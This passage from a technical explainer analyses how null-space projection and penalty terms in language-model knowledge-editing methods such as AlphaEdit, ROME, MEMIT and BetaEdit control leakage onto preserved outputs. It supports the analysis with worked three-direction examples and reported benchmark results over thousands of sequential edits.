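Their second test is more direct. They switched the projector off, kept the same ridge term, and applied about 1,000 CounterFact edits. Efficacy, generalization and specificity stayed almost the same over most of the range of ridge strengths. Projection may have left most of each new key intact, so it made little difference to the updates. The projector may also have reduced leakage without CounterFact's specificity score being sensitive enough to show it.

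The ridge term had a much larger effect. When Yang and colleagues raised its weight from 0.00001 to 10 with the projector fixed, all three scores improved greatly. For a single edit, however, the ridge term scales the leakage and the change in the new fact by the same factor, ‖Pk‖²/(λ₂ + ‖Pk‖²), so raising its weight weakens the edit without changing the ratio between the two.

### An example with three directions

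Suppose W has a single row, keys have three entries, and the eigenvectors of C are the three coordinate axes. Let the eigenvalues be 4, 0.01 and 0.0001, and the cut-off 0.02. The projector blocks the first direction and keeps the other two. The new key is k = (0.8, 0.48, 0.36), which has length one, and the edit must raise the output on k by 1.

Without a projector, the smallest update that does this is k itself, (0.8, 0.48, 0.36), with a norm of 1. Its squared leakage is

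4 × 0.8² + 0.01 × 0.48² + 0.0001 × 0.36² = 2.5623

so the leakage is 1.60. Nearly all of it comes from the first direction.

With the projector, Pk = (0, 0.48, 0.36) and ‖Pk‖ = 0.6. Dividing Pk by ‖Pk‖² = 0.36 gives the update Δ = (0, 1.33, 1.00). It fits exactly, because 1.33 × 0.48 + 1.00 × 0.36 = 1. Its norm is 1/0.6 = 1.67, and its squared leakage is

0.01 × 1.33² + 0.0001 × 1.00² = 0.0179

The leakage is therefore 0.134, a twelfth of its value without the projector. If C is an average, the root-mean-square change in the preserved outputs is about 13% of the change the edit makes to its target.

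The √ε bound is √0.02 × 1.67 = 0.236. The actual figure is lower partly because the largest kept eigenvalue is 0.01, not 0.02, and partly because some of the update lies along the third direction, where the preserved keys have almost no component. Sugawara and Okada's bound gives 0.168, which is closer because the example keeps only two directions.

A lower cut-off would reduce the leakage further. At 0.005 the projector also blocks the second direction, so the update has to be (0, 0, 2.78). This update is larger than before but leaks only 0.0278. With a fixed ridge term, lowering the cut-off also weakens the edit. If λ₂ = 0.04, for example, AlphaEdit closes 90% of the gap at the higher cut-off and 76% at the lower one. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they lowered AlphaEdit's cut-off on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Specificity improved, while efficacy and generalization fell sharply.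 They explain that the removed directions also carry information the edit needs.

### The least an exact fit can leak

ROME also fits the new fact exactly, but it uses the update that least changes the layer's outputs for the preserved keys. The comparison below is derived from ROME's formula and does not come from any of the papers.

Let C^½ be the symmetric matrix whose square is C. Its eigenvalues are the square roots of those of C. The squared leakage is the sum of the diagonal entries of ΔCΔᵀ, so the leakage itself is ‖ΔC^½‖_F. If C has full rank, C^½ has an inverse, and for any update that fits exactly,

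r = Δk = (ΔC^½)(C^−½k)

A matrix cannot stretch a vector by more than its Frobenius norm, so ‖r‖ is at most the leakage times the length of C^−½k. That length is √(kᵀC⁻¹k), which gives

leakage ≥ ‖r‖ / √(kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every update that fits the edit exactly, with or without a projector, has a squared leakage of at least ‖r‖²/(kᵀC⁻¹k). The ROME update, Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ/(kᵀC⁻¹k), reaches this minimum. Its squared leakage is ‖r‖² × kᵀC⁻¹CC⁻¹k/(kᵀC⁻¹k)², which simplifies to ‖r‖²/(kᵀC⁻¹k).

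In the example,

kᵀC⁻¹k = 0.8²/4 + 0.48²/0.01 + 0.36²/0.0001 = 0.16 + 23.04 + 1,296 = 1,319.2

The least possible leakage is therefore 1/√1,319.2 = 0.028. ROME reaches it with the update (0.0002, 0.04, 2.73), which has a norm of 2.73. The projected update has a smaller norm, 1.67, but leaks almost five times as much.

When C has full rank, projection leaks at least as much on the preserved keys as ROME does at equal fit. They leak equally only if the new key has no component along the blocked directions and all the directions it does use have the same eigenvalue, which is very unlikely in a real layer. If C had a zero eigenvalue and the new key had a component along the corresponding eigenvector, projection onto the exact null space could fit the new fact without leakage, and ROME's formula would not apply.

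The argument also covers edits that fall short of their target. Halving the required change halves the minimum leakage, so AlphaEdit's ridge term gives it no advantage. For one edit to one layer, MEMIT's update is the ROME update multiplied by s/(λ₁ + s), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k, so MEMIT leaks as little as possible for the change it makes. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' measurements over many edits, in which AlphaEdit often leaks more than MEMIT, although those runs did not compare the two methods at equal fit.

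In the example, the projected update leaks much more than ROME's because AlphaEdit treats the two kept directions alike, although the preserved keys have much larger components along one than the other. Blocking the first direction does not explain the difference, since the best update that uses only the second and third directions leaks 0.02753, the same as ROME to four significant figures. A penalty on leakage can correct the problem without removing the projector.

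### Advantages of projection

ROME minimizes leakage only for the keys in the sample. It does this by putting almost the whole update along the third direction, where the eigenvalue is 0.0001, so its result depends on that eigenvalue being accurate. The last column of the table shows the leakage on a different kind of text, for which the third eigenvalue is 0.01 and the other two are unchanged.

| Update that fits exactly | Norm | Leakage on sampled keys | Leakage if the third eigenvalue is 0.01 |
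|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest update, no projector | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Projected, cut-off 0.02 | 1.67 | 0.134 | 0.167 |
| Projected, cut-off 0.005 | 2.78 | 0.0278 | 0.278 |
| ROME | 2.73 | 0.0275 | 0.273 |

The projected update with a cut-off of 0.02 now leaks the least. It leaks less than ROME once the third eigenvalue exceeds about 0.0028, 28 times the sampled value. The update with the lower cut-off has the same weakness as ROME because it also relies entirely on the third direction.

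Tiny eigenvalues are hard to estimate even when the text is representative. An eigendecomposition finds the directions that a particular sample uses least, so the smallest eigenvalues tend to come out too low, especially if the sample is not much larger than the number of dimensions. Rounding adds more error, since Yang and colleagues run their editing calculations in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits. In the ResNet-18 layer with eigenvalues from about 0.00002 to 500, a rounding error of one part in ten million of the largest eigenvalue would be 0.00005, which is larger than the smallest eigenvalue. ROME divides by these numbers, so a small absolute error can change its update a lot. AlphaEdit only checks whether each eigenvalue is above or below the cut-off, and for an eigenvalue this small, the error rarely changes the result.

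ROME's larger update is also a risk in itself. For a single edit, the most the update can change the output on any key of length one is the update's norm, which in the example is 2.73 for ROME and 1.67 for the projected update. An editor can ignore this worst case if they trust the sample, because the sampled keys hardly use the third direction. Otherwise, it is a reason to prefer the smaller update.

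The new fact may also depend too much on one small part of the key. The key for a subject varies with the words before the name, so Meng and colleagues use an average. In the example, about 98% of ROME's change to the target comes from the third entry of the key. If that entry fell from 0.36 to 0.18 in another sentence, ROME's edit would produce only 51% of the intended change, while the projected edit would produce 82%. Real keys have thousands of entries, and an edit probably would not depend so heavily on one of them, but the example shows how an update with the least leakage could generalise poorly to paraphrases.

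Projection also keeps edits out of the heavily used directions. ROME's update in the example hardly touches the first direction, but real updates can have a much larger component in such directions. Sugawara and Okada inserted 5,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-2 XL in a single round and measured ‖Δ(I − P)‖_F/‖Δ‖_F, the norm of the part of the update outside the approximate null space as a share of the whole. It was 26.6% for MEMIT, averaged over five layers, and about 0.0003% for AlphaEdit, the limit of their measurement. Because this is a ratio of norms, 26.6% corresponds to only about 7% of the squared norm. Most of MEMIT's update was therefore in the approximate null space even without a projector, as the factor C⁻¹ would suggest.

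Sugawara and Okada caution that an update can still leak when its share is at the measurement limit. In the example, the projected update has nothing outside the approximate null space and leaks 0.134, while ROME has about 0.006% outside and leaks 0.028. They report the share because an unnormalised leakage norm mostly reflects the overall size of the update. The share is therefore useful for checking whether an editor's updates stay within the space its projector allows, but it doesn't measure leakage along the kept directions.

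AlphaEdit's and MEMIT's scores give mixed evidence on how much the blocked directions matter. The two methods preserved the model's original answers about related subjects almost equally often (64.43% and 64.42% of the time), but more of AlphaEdit's edits succeeded (97.08% against 90.80%). The methods also differ in their other penalty terms, so the projector may not be the reason for the higher success rate.

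Another of their tests changes only the projection. They divided the 5,000 facts among ten simulated institutions, combined the resulting MEMIT updates, and then removed everything outside the approximate null space. Before the projection, the combined update scored almost the same as ordinary MEMIT. The projection raised the share of preserved answers from 64.34% to 71.90% and lowered edit success from 90.75% to 82.45%, so the part of the update in the heavily used directions had been helping the model learn the new facts and disrupting its old answers. Some of the improvement in preserved answers may come from weaker editing, since an unedited model would preserve 100% of them.

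## How small leaks add up over many edits

The leak of 0.134 in the three-direction example comes from one edit. A developer who keeps a model up to date might apply thousands of edits to the same weights, and the outputs meant to be preserved then shift by the sum of all the leaks. This sum grows fastest when the leaks point in the same direction, because leaks in unrelated directions partly cancel.

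### Single terms and cross terms

Let Δₜ be the update for edit t, and let M = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T be the total change to the weights after T edits. The squared leakage of the total is

‖MK₀‖² = Σ ‖ΔₜK₀‖² + 2 Σ ⟨ΔₛK₀, ΔₜK₀⟩

where the first sum runs over edits and the second over pairs of edits. The inner product ⟨A, B⟩ multiplies the matching entries of two matrices and adds up the results. It is positive if two edits push the preserved outputs the same way and negative if one partly undoes the other. A run of 100 edits has 100 single terms but 4,950 pairs, so the cross terms can dominate even if each is small.

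If every edit leaks the same amount ℓ, and the average cosine similarity between two leaks is ρ (0 for unrelated leaks, 1 for identical directions), the formula becomes

leakage = ℓ√(T + T(T − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0 this is ℓ√T, and with ρ = 1 it is ℓT. For ℓ = 0.134:

| Edits | Unrelated leaks (ρ = 0) | Slightly aligned (ρ = 0.01) | Fully aligned (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
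| 100 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 13.4 |
| 10,000 | 13.4 | 135 | 1,340 |

A similarity of ρ = 0.01 has little effect on leakage over the first few edits. After about 1/ρ = 100 edits, the cross terms outweigh the single terms, and leakage then grows almost in proportion to the number of edits, T. A test of a few dozen edits could therefore miss most of the problem.

For edits made one at a time, each update is Δₜ = aₜbₜᵀ, where the column aₜ is the residual and the row bₜᵀ depends on the new key. The cross term for edits s and t is (aₛᵀaₜ)(bₛᵀCbₜ), which is zero if either factor is zero. Some residuals probably point in similar directions, because many CounterFact edits have the same new object, such as English for a person's mother tongue.

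*DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split to study how edits disturb one another. It calls aₜ the influence vector and bₜ the activation vector, and it measures superimposed noise, the change in the output on an edited key caused by all the other edits. On GPT-2 XL, the average product of one edit's key and another's activation vector was much smaller for AlphaEdit than for MEMIT. AlphaEdit's success rate still declined as the noise grew, and fell sharply once the noise passed a certain level.

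DeltaEdit therefore also keeps new influence vectors nearly perpendicular to earlier ones whenever the noise exceeds a moving threshold. The published version, *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2026), reports a 16.8% improvement in editing performance over the strongest baseline. The constraint was designed to protect edited facts, but perpendicular influence vectors would also remove the cross terms from leakage and leave only √T growth. But the outputs of W in LLaMA3-8B have 4,096 entries, so at most 4,096 influence vectors can be perpendicular to one another. DeltaEdit stops blocking directions at three quarters of that number.

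### Residuals measured on an edited model

Growth in proportion to T requires every edit to have a residual of about the same size, which depends on how the editor chooses the targets. Suppose the editor had fixed every target v before the first edit, and let q = v − Wk be the gap between a target and the original model's output. After earlier edits have added M to the weights, the residual is q − Mk, which is smaller than q if those edits have already moved the output towards the target.

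This correction limits the total even for AlphaEdit without its history term. The following bound comes from AlphaEdit's formula and not from any of the papers. Each new edit changes M only along the direction of Pk. Its component there becomes a weighted average of the old component and q/‖Pk‖, with weights proportional to λ₂ and ‖Pk‖². The squared norm of M can therefore rise by at most ‖q‖²/(λ₂ + ‖Pk‖²), so after T edits

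‖M‖_F ≤ √(T/λ₂) × (the largest ‖q‖)

Leakage is at most √ε times this norm, so it can't outgrow √T either, as long as the gaps q stay bounded.

In practice, the editor searches for each target on the current model, and Cao and colleagues describe the residual as the vector that the search learns. The editor therefore in effect measures each target from the current output, including any disturbance from earlier edits. The residual then need not shrink when M grows, and M can grow in proportion to T. A damaged model may also need a larger change before it gives the new answer. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, attribute the degradation of edited models to over-optimised internal activations and continuous growth in the norm of the edited matrices. Over-optimisation contributes to the norm growth, because a target further from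 the current output than the answer requires makes the update larger.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, provide a way to see how much the changing model matters. They prove that AlphaEdit with its history term reaches exactly the same weights whether it applies the edits one after another or all at once, provided the keys and targets are the same. Let S be the sum of kkᵀP over the edits so far, including the current one. The update at step t satisfies

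Δₜ(S + λ₂I) = (q − Mₜ₋₁k)kᵀP

where Mₜ₋₁ is the total before this step. Moving the Mₜ₋₁ term to the left and adding the corresponding equation for the earlier edits gives Mₜ(S + λ₂I) = Σ qkᵀP, which is the equation for applying every edit at once. The proof works only if each residual uses the current weights.

Wang and colleagues then compared editing in sequence with editing all at once, applying 2,000 CounterFact edits in 20 batches of 100 or in one batch of 2,000. On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit's specificity was almost the same, 83.06% in sequence and 83.38% at once. On LLaMA3-8B, specificity was 68.57% in sequence and 87.37% at once, while generalization was 93.93% in sequence and 77.12% at once. The LLaMA3-8B differences are large, although Wang and colleagues call the differences between the procedures slight and attribute them to recomputing the values after each edit. Something that the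 single-matrix proof leaves out must cause the differences, most likely the changing targets and keys or the way the method divides each edit among several layers.

### Keys that go stale between layers

The key in a given layer depends on the hidden state from the layer below. In the notation of Cao and colleagues,

k = σ(W_in γ(h + a))

where h is the hidden state from the layer below, a is the output of the current layer's attention block, γ is a normalisation step, W_in is the MLP's first matrix and σ is the non-linear function. The output of the edited matrix in the layer below is part of h, so an edit there changes the keys here.

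Editing methods usually change layers 4 to 8 of LLaMA3-8B. For any fixed text, the keys in layer 4 stay the same because no earlier weights are edited, but the keys in layers 5 to 8 can shift. AlphaEdit nevertheless computes C and P only once for each layer, on the unedited model.

Suppose edits in lower layers have changed a layer's preserved keys from K₀ to K₀ + E. The layer now returns

(W + M)(K₀ + E) = V₀ + MK₀ + WE + ME

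The term MK₀ is the usual leakage. WE is the disturbance from lower layers passing through the original weights, and ME is the effect of this layer's edits on the shifted part of the keys. Measuring leakage on the original K₀ alone omits the last two terms, so it can understate how far the layer's outputs have moved. E would be zero if every layer had an exact null space and the keys never left the span of K₀, but with approximate null spaces, leakage from each layer carries into the next.

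The shift can also make a projector less suitable for its own layer. In the three-direction example, suppose edits to lower layers add a typical shift of 0.1 along the third direction, unrelated to the original keys. That direction's eigenvalue then rises to about 0.01, and the projected update leaks 0.167 instead of 0.134, the same amount as on the different kind of text. The recorded keys of earlier edits also become outdated, but the history term still protects them as the editor recorded them.

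Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied editing methods that normalise gradients with a running mean and variance, updated after every batch. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, performance collapsed when they removed this normalisation. With it, two of the methods did better on the second half of a 20,000-edit sequence if they had already applied the first half. Ma and colleagues prove that the updates become nearly orthogonal and keep a bounded norm if the drift in the gradient statistics shrinks quickly enough. The result doesn't carry over directly to AlphaEdit, because these methods track gradients rather than the preserved keys' second-moment matrix, but it shows that a long history of edits need not make later ones worse.

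### Leakage over 2,000 edits

Liu and colleagues measured the leakage of the running total M while applying 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence to LLaMA3-8B. AlphaEdit's leakage grew both with and without its history term, and was often higher than MEMIT's. An exact null space would have kept leakage at zero, so this growth confirms that truncation has a cumulative effect. Liu and colleagues do not report how similar the individual leaks are or fit a growth rate, so their results do not establish whether the total grows more like √T or T.

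Wang and colleagues found a similar ordering on LLaMA3-8B with a different measure. After 2,000 edits, with history terms in both methods, they tested the model on held-out Wikipedia text. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 9.27 to 10.79 with AlphaEdit and to 9.70 with MEMIT. The edited model's most likely next token matched the original's 85% of the time with AlphaEdit and 90% with MEMIT. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, perplexity rose from 9.15 to 9.35 with AlphaEdit and to 9.39 with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's disadvantage may therefore be specific to LLaMA3-8B or to the settings used there.

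AlphaEdit has no mechanism for reversing leaks once they occur. When Wang and colleagues put the dropped preservation term back into the equation for a new update, they found that AlphaEdit omits

−(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ)K₀K₀ᵀP = −MCP

The omission includes the leak from the current update and all earlier ones. Each leak may be small enough to ignore, but their sum can keep growing.

One experiment tested whether the omission matters by requiring LLaMA3-8B to retain only the latest batch of edits. With the full equation, the model scored 0.548 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, close to its original 0.562. With the simplified equation, it scored 0.014 on MMLU and zero on five other language tasks.

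Leakage probably explains only part of this large difference. The full equation also erases earlier edits, because it pulls the outputs on K₀ back towards their original values and nothing in this task protects those edits. In a related run, efficacy on facts that the model was meant to forget returned to 8.39%, compared with 7.85% before any editing. The healthy model therefore kept little more than the latest batch of changes, while the damaged one had accumulated all of them.

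### Why protecting earlier edits reduces the total change

Truncation leakage begins with the first edit and disturbs the preserved keys because P keeps directions that those keys use slightly. Earlier edits create a separate problem, which *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls null-space drift. The projector is computed only from K₀, but the protected set now includes earlier edits, so the mismatch between them grows. This would happen even if the null space of K₀ were exact.

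A history term obviously helps a model to retain its earlier edits. Liu and colleagues wanted to explain why it also preserves general abilities, and they did so by comparing two versions of MEMIT for edits made one at a time. The history-aware update is

Δₜ = rₜkₜᵀ(kₜkₜᵀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜ₋₁kₜ₋₁ᵀ + λ₁C)⁻¹

The version without history leaves out the terms for the earlier keys, k₁ to kₜ₋₁.

Theorem 1 in the BetaEdit paper states that, for two or more edits, the total update has a smaller Frobenius norm with history than without. The theorem assumes that the edits are non-conflicting, meaning ⟨Δᵢ, Δⱼ⟩ is at least zero for every pair. This assumption is meant to rule out cases such as two edits that give France different capitals and partly cancel each other.

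In the proof sketch, the earlier keys in the bracket push each new update away from directions that earlier edits used. The inner product of two updates is then no larger than it would be without those keys. Because ‖M‖² is the sum of the updates' squared norms plus twice their pairwise inner products, smaller inner products tend to make the total smaller. Liu and colleagues leave the full proof to a supplement.

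But the sketch covers only the cross terms, and the single terms can increase. An update that must avoid an earlier key may need to be larger to achieve the same change. Suppose W has one row, λ₁C is 0.01 times the identity matrix, and the keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with residuals of 1 and 3. The first update is (0.99, 0) under both methods. The second is (1.49, 1.49) without history and (0.03, 2.94) with it. All the inner products are positive, as the theorem requires, yet the sum of the two updates has a norm of 3.11 with history and 2.90 without.

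The theorem therefore needs a further condition. If the second residual is 1 instead of 3, history reduces the norm from 1.57 to 1.40. History also reduces the norm, from 1.80 to 1.63, if the residual stays at 3 but λ₁C is the full identity matrix. Strong regularisation like MEMIT's may make the theorem's conclusion hold in most real runs.

In the example, both methods have the same second residual because their first updates are identical. After the second edit their weights differ, so their third residuals generally differ too. Comparing inner products as if the residuals were equal ignores this difference, and the method with smaller updates in the sketch could have larger residuals later.

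The non-conflict assumption also ensures only that the norm of M never decreases over time. Liu and colleagues state that it ensures this for leakage too, but the cross terms in leakage weight each direction by its eigenvalue, so leakage can fall while the norm grows. For example, if two directions have eigenvalues 0.01 and 0.0001, and the updates are (1, 1) and (−0.5, 1), the inner product of the updates is 0.5, so they count as non-conflicting. The second update raises the norm of the total from 1.41 to 2.06, but leakage falls from 0.100 to 0.054 because the second update reverses half of the first in the direction that preserved keys use more.

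In real models, the eigenvalues of C are very unequal. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, examined about 40 million keys from layer 8 of LLaMA3-8B and of GPT-J. In each model, the largest 1% of the singular values of K₀ made up over 23% of their sum. The eigenvalues of C are the squares of these values (up to a constant if C is an average), so they are even more concentrated. The paper's formula for the expected output change weights an update by the same second moments, so the plain norm of M is an imperfect measure of leakage.

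The updates are also unlikely to satisfy the assumption that every pair has a non-negative inner product. A run of 2,000 edits has about two million pairs. If the updates were unrelated, roughly half of the inner products would be slightly negative, even if every edit concerned a different subject and none contradicted another. Assuming that the updates align on average is more realistic.

The equivalence that Wang and colleagues proved gives a more direct explanation, and it extends to MEMIT. With fixed keys and targets, the history-aware total is the matrix M that minimises

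Σ ‖(W + M)kₜ − vₜ‖² + λ₁‖MK₀‖²

The penalty applies to the leakage of the total, including all cross terms, although the editor never computes that total in a single step. The objective equals Σ‖qₜ‖² when M is zero, so its minimum can't be larger. Leakage is therefore at most √(T/λ₁) times the largest ‖q‖, without any assumption about conflicts. History-aware AlphaEdit minimises a similar sum, but with λ₂‖M‖² in place of the leakage penalty, so it limits leakage only indirectly, through the size of M.

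In Liu and colleagues' runs on LLaMA3-8B, the history-aware updates had the smaller total norm, and the difference widened over 2,000 edits. But the history term helps some models more than others. When Wang and colleagues removed it from AlphaEdit, perplexity after 2,000 edits was 566,288 on LLaMA3-8B but 9.78 on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Other ways to shrink the total

History-aware editing does not seem to work only by making updates smaller. Liu and colleagues tried three other ways of shrinking updates on LLaMA3-8B. All three reduced the total norm somewhat, but they also notably lowered editing success.

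MEMIT-30000 doubles λ₁ from 15,000 to 30,000. MEMIT closes the fraction s/(λ₁ + s) of a single edit's gap, where s = kᵀC⁻¹k as before. With the doubled λ₁, an edit with s = 15,000 would close a third of its gap instead of half, and one with s = 150,000 would close 83% instead of 91%. The stronger penalty weakens edits whether or not they overlap with earlier ones.

MEMIT-R keeps the form of the history-aware formula but replaces the earlier keys with keys from the subjects of randomly chosen edits. It adds the same number of extra terms to the bracket, so it helps separate the benefit of protecting the right keys from that of more regularisation. Its weaker editing performance suggests that the choice of keys matters. The control may be slightly unfair, because some random keys could belong to facts that the editor has yet to change, and protecting them could make those later edits harder.

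RECT computes an ordinary update and then sets its smallest entries to zero. The remaining entries no longer solve the problem the full update solved, and Wang and colleagues show that the resulting errors accumulate from step to step. They built a history-aware version of RECT and added a correction that feeds each step's error into the next update. On LLaMA3-8B, the correction raised generalization from 83.60% to 94.34% and lowered specificity from 84.86% to 81.56%. When RECT kept only the largest 20% of entries, efficacy was 60.07% without the correction and 98.50% with it. So most of RECT's lost editing success comes from leaving these errors uncorrected, and an editing method can recover it while still zeroing the smallest entries of every update.

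## Penalty terms that compensate for the approximation

AlphaEdit drops MEMIT's preservation term, which is zero only if the null space is exact. BetaEdit, by Liu and colleagues, restores the term. The projector still blocks the heavily used directions, and the restored term penalizes leakage along the others.

### Putting the preservation term back

For new keys K₁ with residuals R, BetaEdit's objective is MEMIT's with ΔP in place of Δ, plus a ridge term:

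minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖ΔP‖² + λ₁‖(W + ΔP)K₀ − V₀‖²

Since WK₀ = V₀, the last term is λ₁‖ΔPK₀‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

(ΔPK₁ − R)K₁ᵀP + λ₂ΔP + λ₁ΔPCP = 0

and collecting the terms in ΔP gives

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(λ₂I + (K₁K₁ᵀ + λ₁C)P)⁻¹

The only difference from AlphaEdit's formula for a single batch is λ₁CP. With an exact null space CP would be zero and the two formulas would agree. (EvoEdit relies on the same kind of cancellation for earlier edits: Lyu and colleagues drop the penalty on them because an updated projector covers their keys.)

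For sequential editing, BetaEdit adds the keys of earlier edits to the bracket, as AlphaEdit does, and also recomputes P from time to time. If the projector, keys and targets stay fixed, the equivalence between editing in sequence and editing all at once still holds. The total change M after T edits then minimises the summed errors on all the edits plus λ₂‖M‖² + λ₁‖MK₀‖², so the penalty covers the accumulated leak and not only the latest one. By the same reasoning as in the previous section,

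leakage ≤ √(Tε / (λ₂ + λ₁ε)) × (the largest ‖q‖)

where q is again the gap between a target and the original model's output. With λ₁ = 0 this is the bound for AlphaEdit. The penalty lowers it by a factor of √(1 + λ₁ε/λ₂), but it still grows like √T.

### What each direction costs

Let the cost of a direction be what an update of strength one along it adds to the objective, not counting the errors on edited keys. For an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue σ, the costs are:

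| Method | σ below ε | σ of ε or more |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | λ₁σ | λ₁σ |
| AlphaEdit | λ₂ | blocked |
| BetaEdit | λ₂ + λ₁σ | blocked |

MEMIT's penalty decreases as σ decreases, so an update can be very large along a direction that barely appears in the sampled text. AlphaEdit applies the same penalty to a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.0001 as to one with an eigenvalue of 0.01, although the same update leaks ten times as much along the second direction. BetaEdit's penalty increases with σ and is always at least λ₂.

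For a single edit the costs determine the whole solution. Let cᵢ be the cost of direction i and xᵢ the new key's component along it. The update's component along direction i is r(xᵢ/cᵢ)/(1 + E), where

E = x₁²/c₁ + x₂²/c₂ + x₃²/c₃ + …

and blocked directions add nothing to the sum. The edit closes the fraction E/(1 + E) of its gap. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu and colleagues call E the editability of the edit and give this fraction for MEMIT, AlphaEdit and a relaxed form of ROME. BetaEdit's version follows from the same algebra.

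In the three-direction example, the eigenvalues are 4, 0.01 and 0.0001, the cut-off is 0.02, the new key is (0.8, 0.48, 0.36), and the residual is 1. With λ₂ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.01λ₁ for the second direction and 0.01 + 0.0001λ₁ for the third.

| λ₁ | Fraction of the gap closed | Leakage | Leakage per unit of fit | Leakage if the third eigenvalue is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.973 | 0.130 | 0.134 | 0.162 |
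| 1 | 0.961 | 0.096 | 0.100 | 0.169 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.222 |
| 100 | 0.870 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.234 |
| 1,000 | 0.546 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.149 |

Raising λ₁ from 0 to 10 reduces leakage by 72%, to 0.037, and lowers fit by four percentage points. A stronger ridge term could reduce leakage to the same level, but λ₂ would have to rise to about 0.95 and the edit would close only 27% of its gap. The ridge term shrinks the whole update, while the λ₁ penalty moves it from the second direction to the third, where the same change leaks less.

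Raising λ₁ above 100 barely reduces leakage per unit of fit, which is already close to 0.0275, the lowest that any update achieves in this example. A larger penalty mostly weakens the edit.

The last column uses the other kind of text from the earlier comparison with ROME, for which the third eigenvalue is 0.01. On that text the penalty raises leakage from 0.162 at λ₁ = 0 to 0.222 at λ₁ = 10, because the update depends on a direction that wrongly appears almost unused in the sample. BetaEdit therefore shares some of ROME's dependence on accurate small eigenvalues. The ridge term limits the problem by keeping a minimum penalty on every direction.

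### How large the penalty has to be

Along a kept direction, the penalty adds at most λ₁ε to the objective. With BetaEdit's λ₂ of 10 and ε of 0.02, this bound equals the ridge term only when λ₁ = 500. If λ₁ is much smaller, BetaEdit is nearly the same as AlphaEdit, except that it recomputes the projector.

Liu and colleagues tested six values of λ₁ on LLaMA3-8B with 5,000 CounterFact edits. At 0 and 10, efficacy and specificity both fell almost to zero. Larger values improved both, but at 10,000 efficacy fell again while specificity stayed high.

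The cost formula offers an explanation for both ends of this range. If C is an average, the mean of xᵢ² over the preserved keys is σᵢ, so the mean of E is the sum of σ/(λ₂ + λ₁σ) over the kept directions. Each term is at most ε/(λ₂ + λ₁ε), and a LLaMA3-8B key has 14,336 entries, so there are at most 14,336 terms. This puts an upper limit on how much of its gap a single edit to one layer can close on average, provided that new keys resemble the preserved ones:

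| λ₁ | Cost at the cut-off | Upper limit on average fit | Upper limit if ε applies to λ₁C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 97% | none |
| 10 | 10.2 | 97% | 74% |
| 100 | 12 | 96% | 22% |
| 500 | 20 | 93% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 210 | 58% | 0.3% |

With λ₁ = 10, the added term increases the total penalty on a change in any direction by at most 2%, which is too little to make much difference. With λ₁ = 10,000, an average edit closes at most 58% of its gap, and probably much less, since most of the kept eigenvalues are presumably well below the cut-off.

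The final column concerns an ambiguity in the method. The BetaEdit paper builds P from λ₁C plus the second moments of earlier edits' keys, and keeps eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.02. Multiplying C by λ₁ changes an approximate null space, though not an exact one. A cut-off of 0.02 on λ₁C is a cut-off of 0.02/λ₁ on C, or 0.00004 when λ₁ = 500. Sweeping λ₁ would therefore change the projector as well as the penalty. The penalty would hardly matter, because λ₁σ would be below 0.02 in every kept direction, compared with a ridge term of 10.

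Varying the cut-off alone could produce the same pattern of results. A small λ₁ would leave too many directions free, and a large one would leave too little room for new facts. With λ₁ = 0, the matrix would contain no preserved keys, so the projector would not protect them.

But if ε applied to λ₁C, edits at λ₁ = 500 would close no more than about 5% of their gaps on average. They could hardly succeed as often as BetaEdit's do, unless the keys of edited subjects lie much more in rarely used directions than ordinary keys do. This suggests that the experiments applied the cut-off to C itself. Anyone reproducing the sweep should first check this in the released code, because the best λ₁ for one version would be a poor choice for the other.

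### What happens without the penalty

The most direct evidence for the penalty comes from an ablation that removed it. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, made one at a time, BetaEdit's efficacy was 89.0% on LLaMA3-8B and 90.3% on Qwen3-4B. Without the penalty, efficacy was zero on both models. MMLU scores fell from 59.0 and 60.9 to 10.0, so the models had lost their general abilities as well as the edits.

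The penalty helped GPT-J only slightly. Efficacy was 96.6% with it and 95.9% without it, and after 10,000 edits the figures were 86.0% and 82.2%. GPT-J's MMLU scores are little evidence either way, because they stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It is unclear why GPT-J is so robust. The singular values of its preserved keys are about as concentrated as LLaMA3-8B's, at least in layer 8, so the overall shape of the spectrum does not explain its robustness.

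The same division appears between existing methods. All of the following runs had history terms, and the figures are efficacy after 5,000 edits:

| Method | LLaMA3-8B, CounterFact | Qwen3-4B, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact | LLaMA3-8B, ZsRE | Qwen3-4B, ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 87.1 | 85.3 | 74.5 | 97.0 | 95.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 0 | 0 | 95.9 | 84.2 | 89.1 |
| BetaEdit without the penalty | 0 | 0 | 95.9 | 0 | 0 |
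| BetaEdit | 89.0 | 90.3 | 96.6 | 97.4 | 96.7 |

MEMIT has a leakage penalty and no projector. On CounterFact, it did not collapse on the two models where AlphaEdit did. It did worse than AlphaEdit on GPT-J, where the penalty is hardly needed, possibly because a λ₁ of 15,000 restricts its edits.

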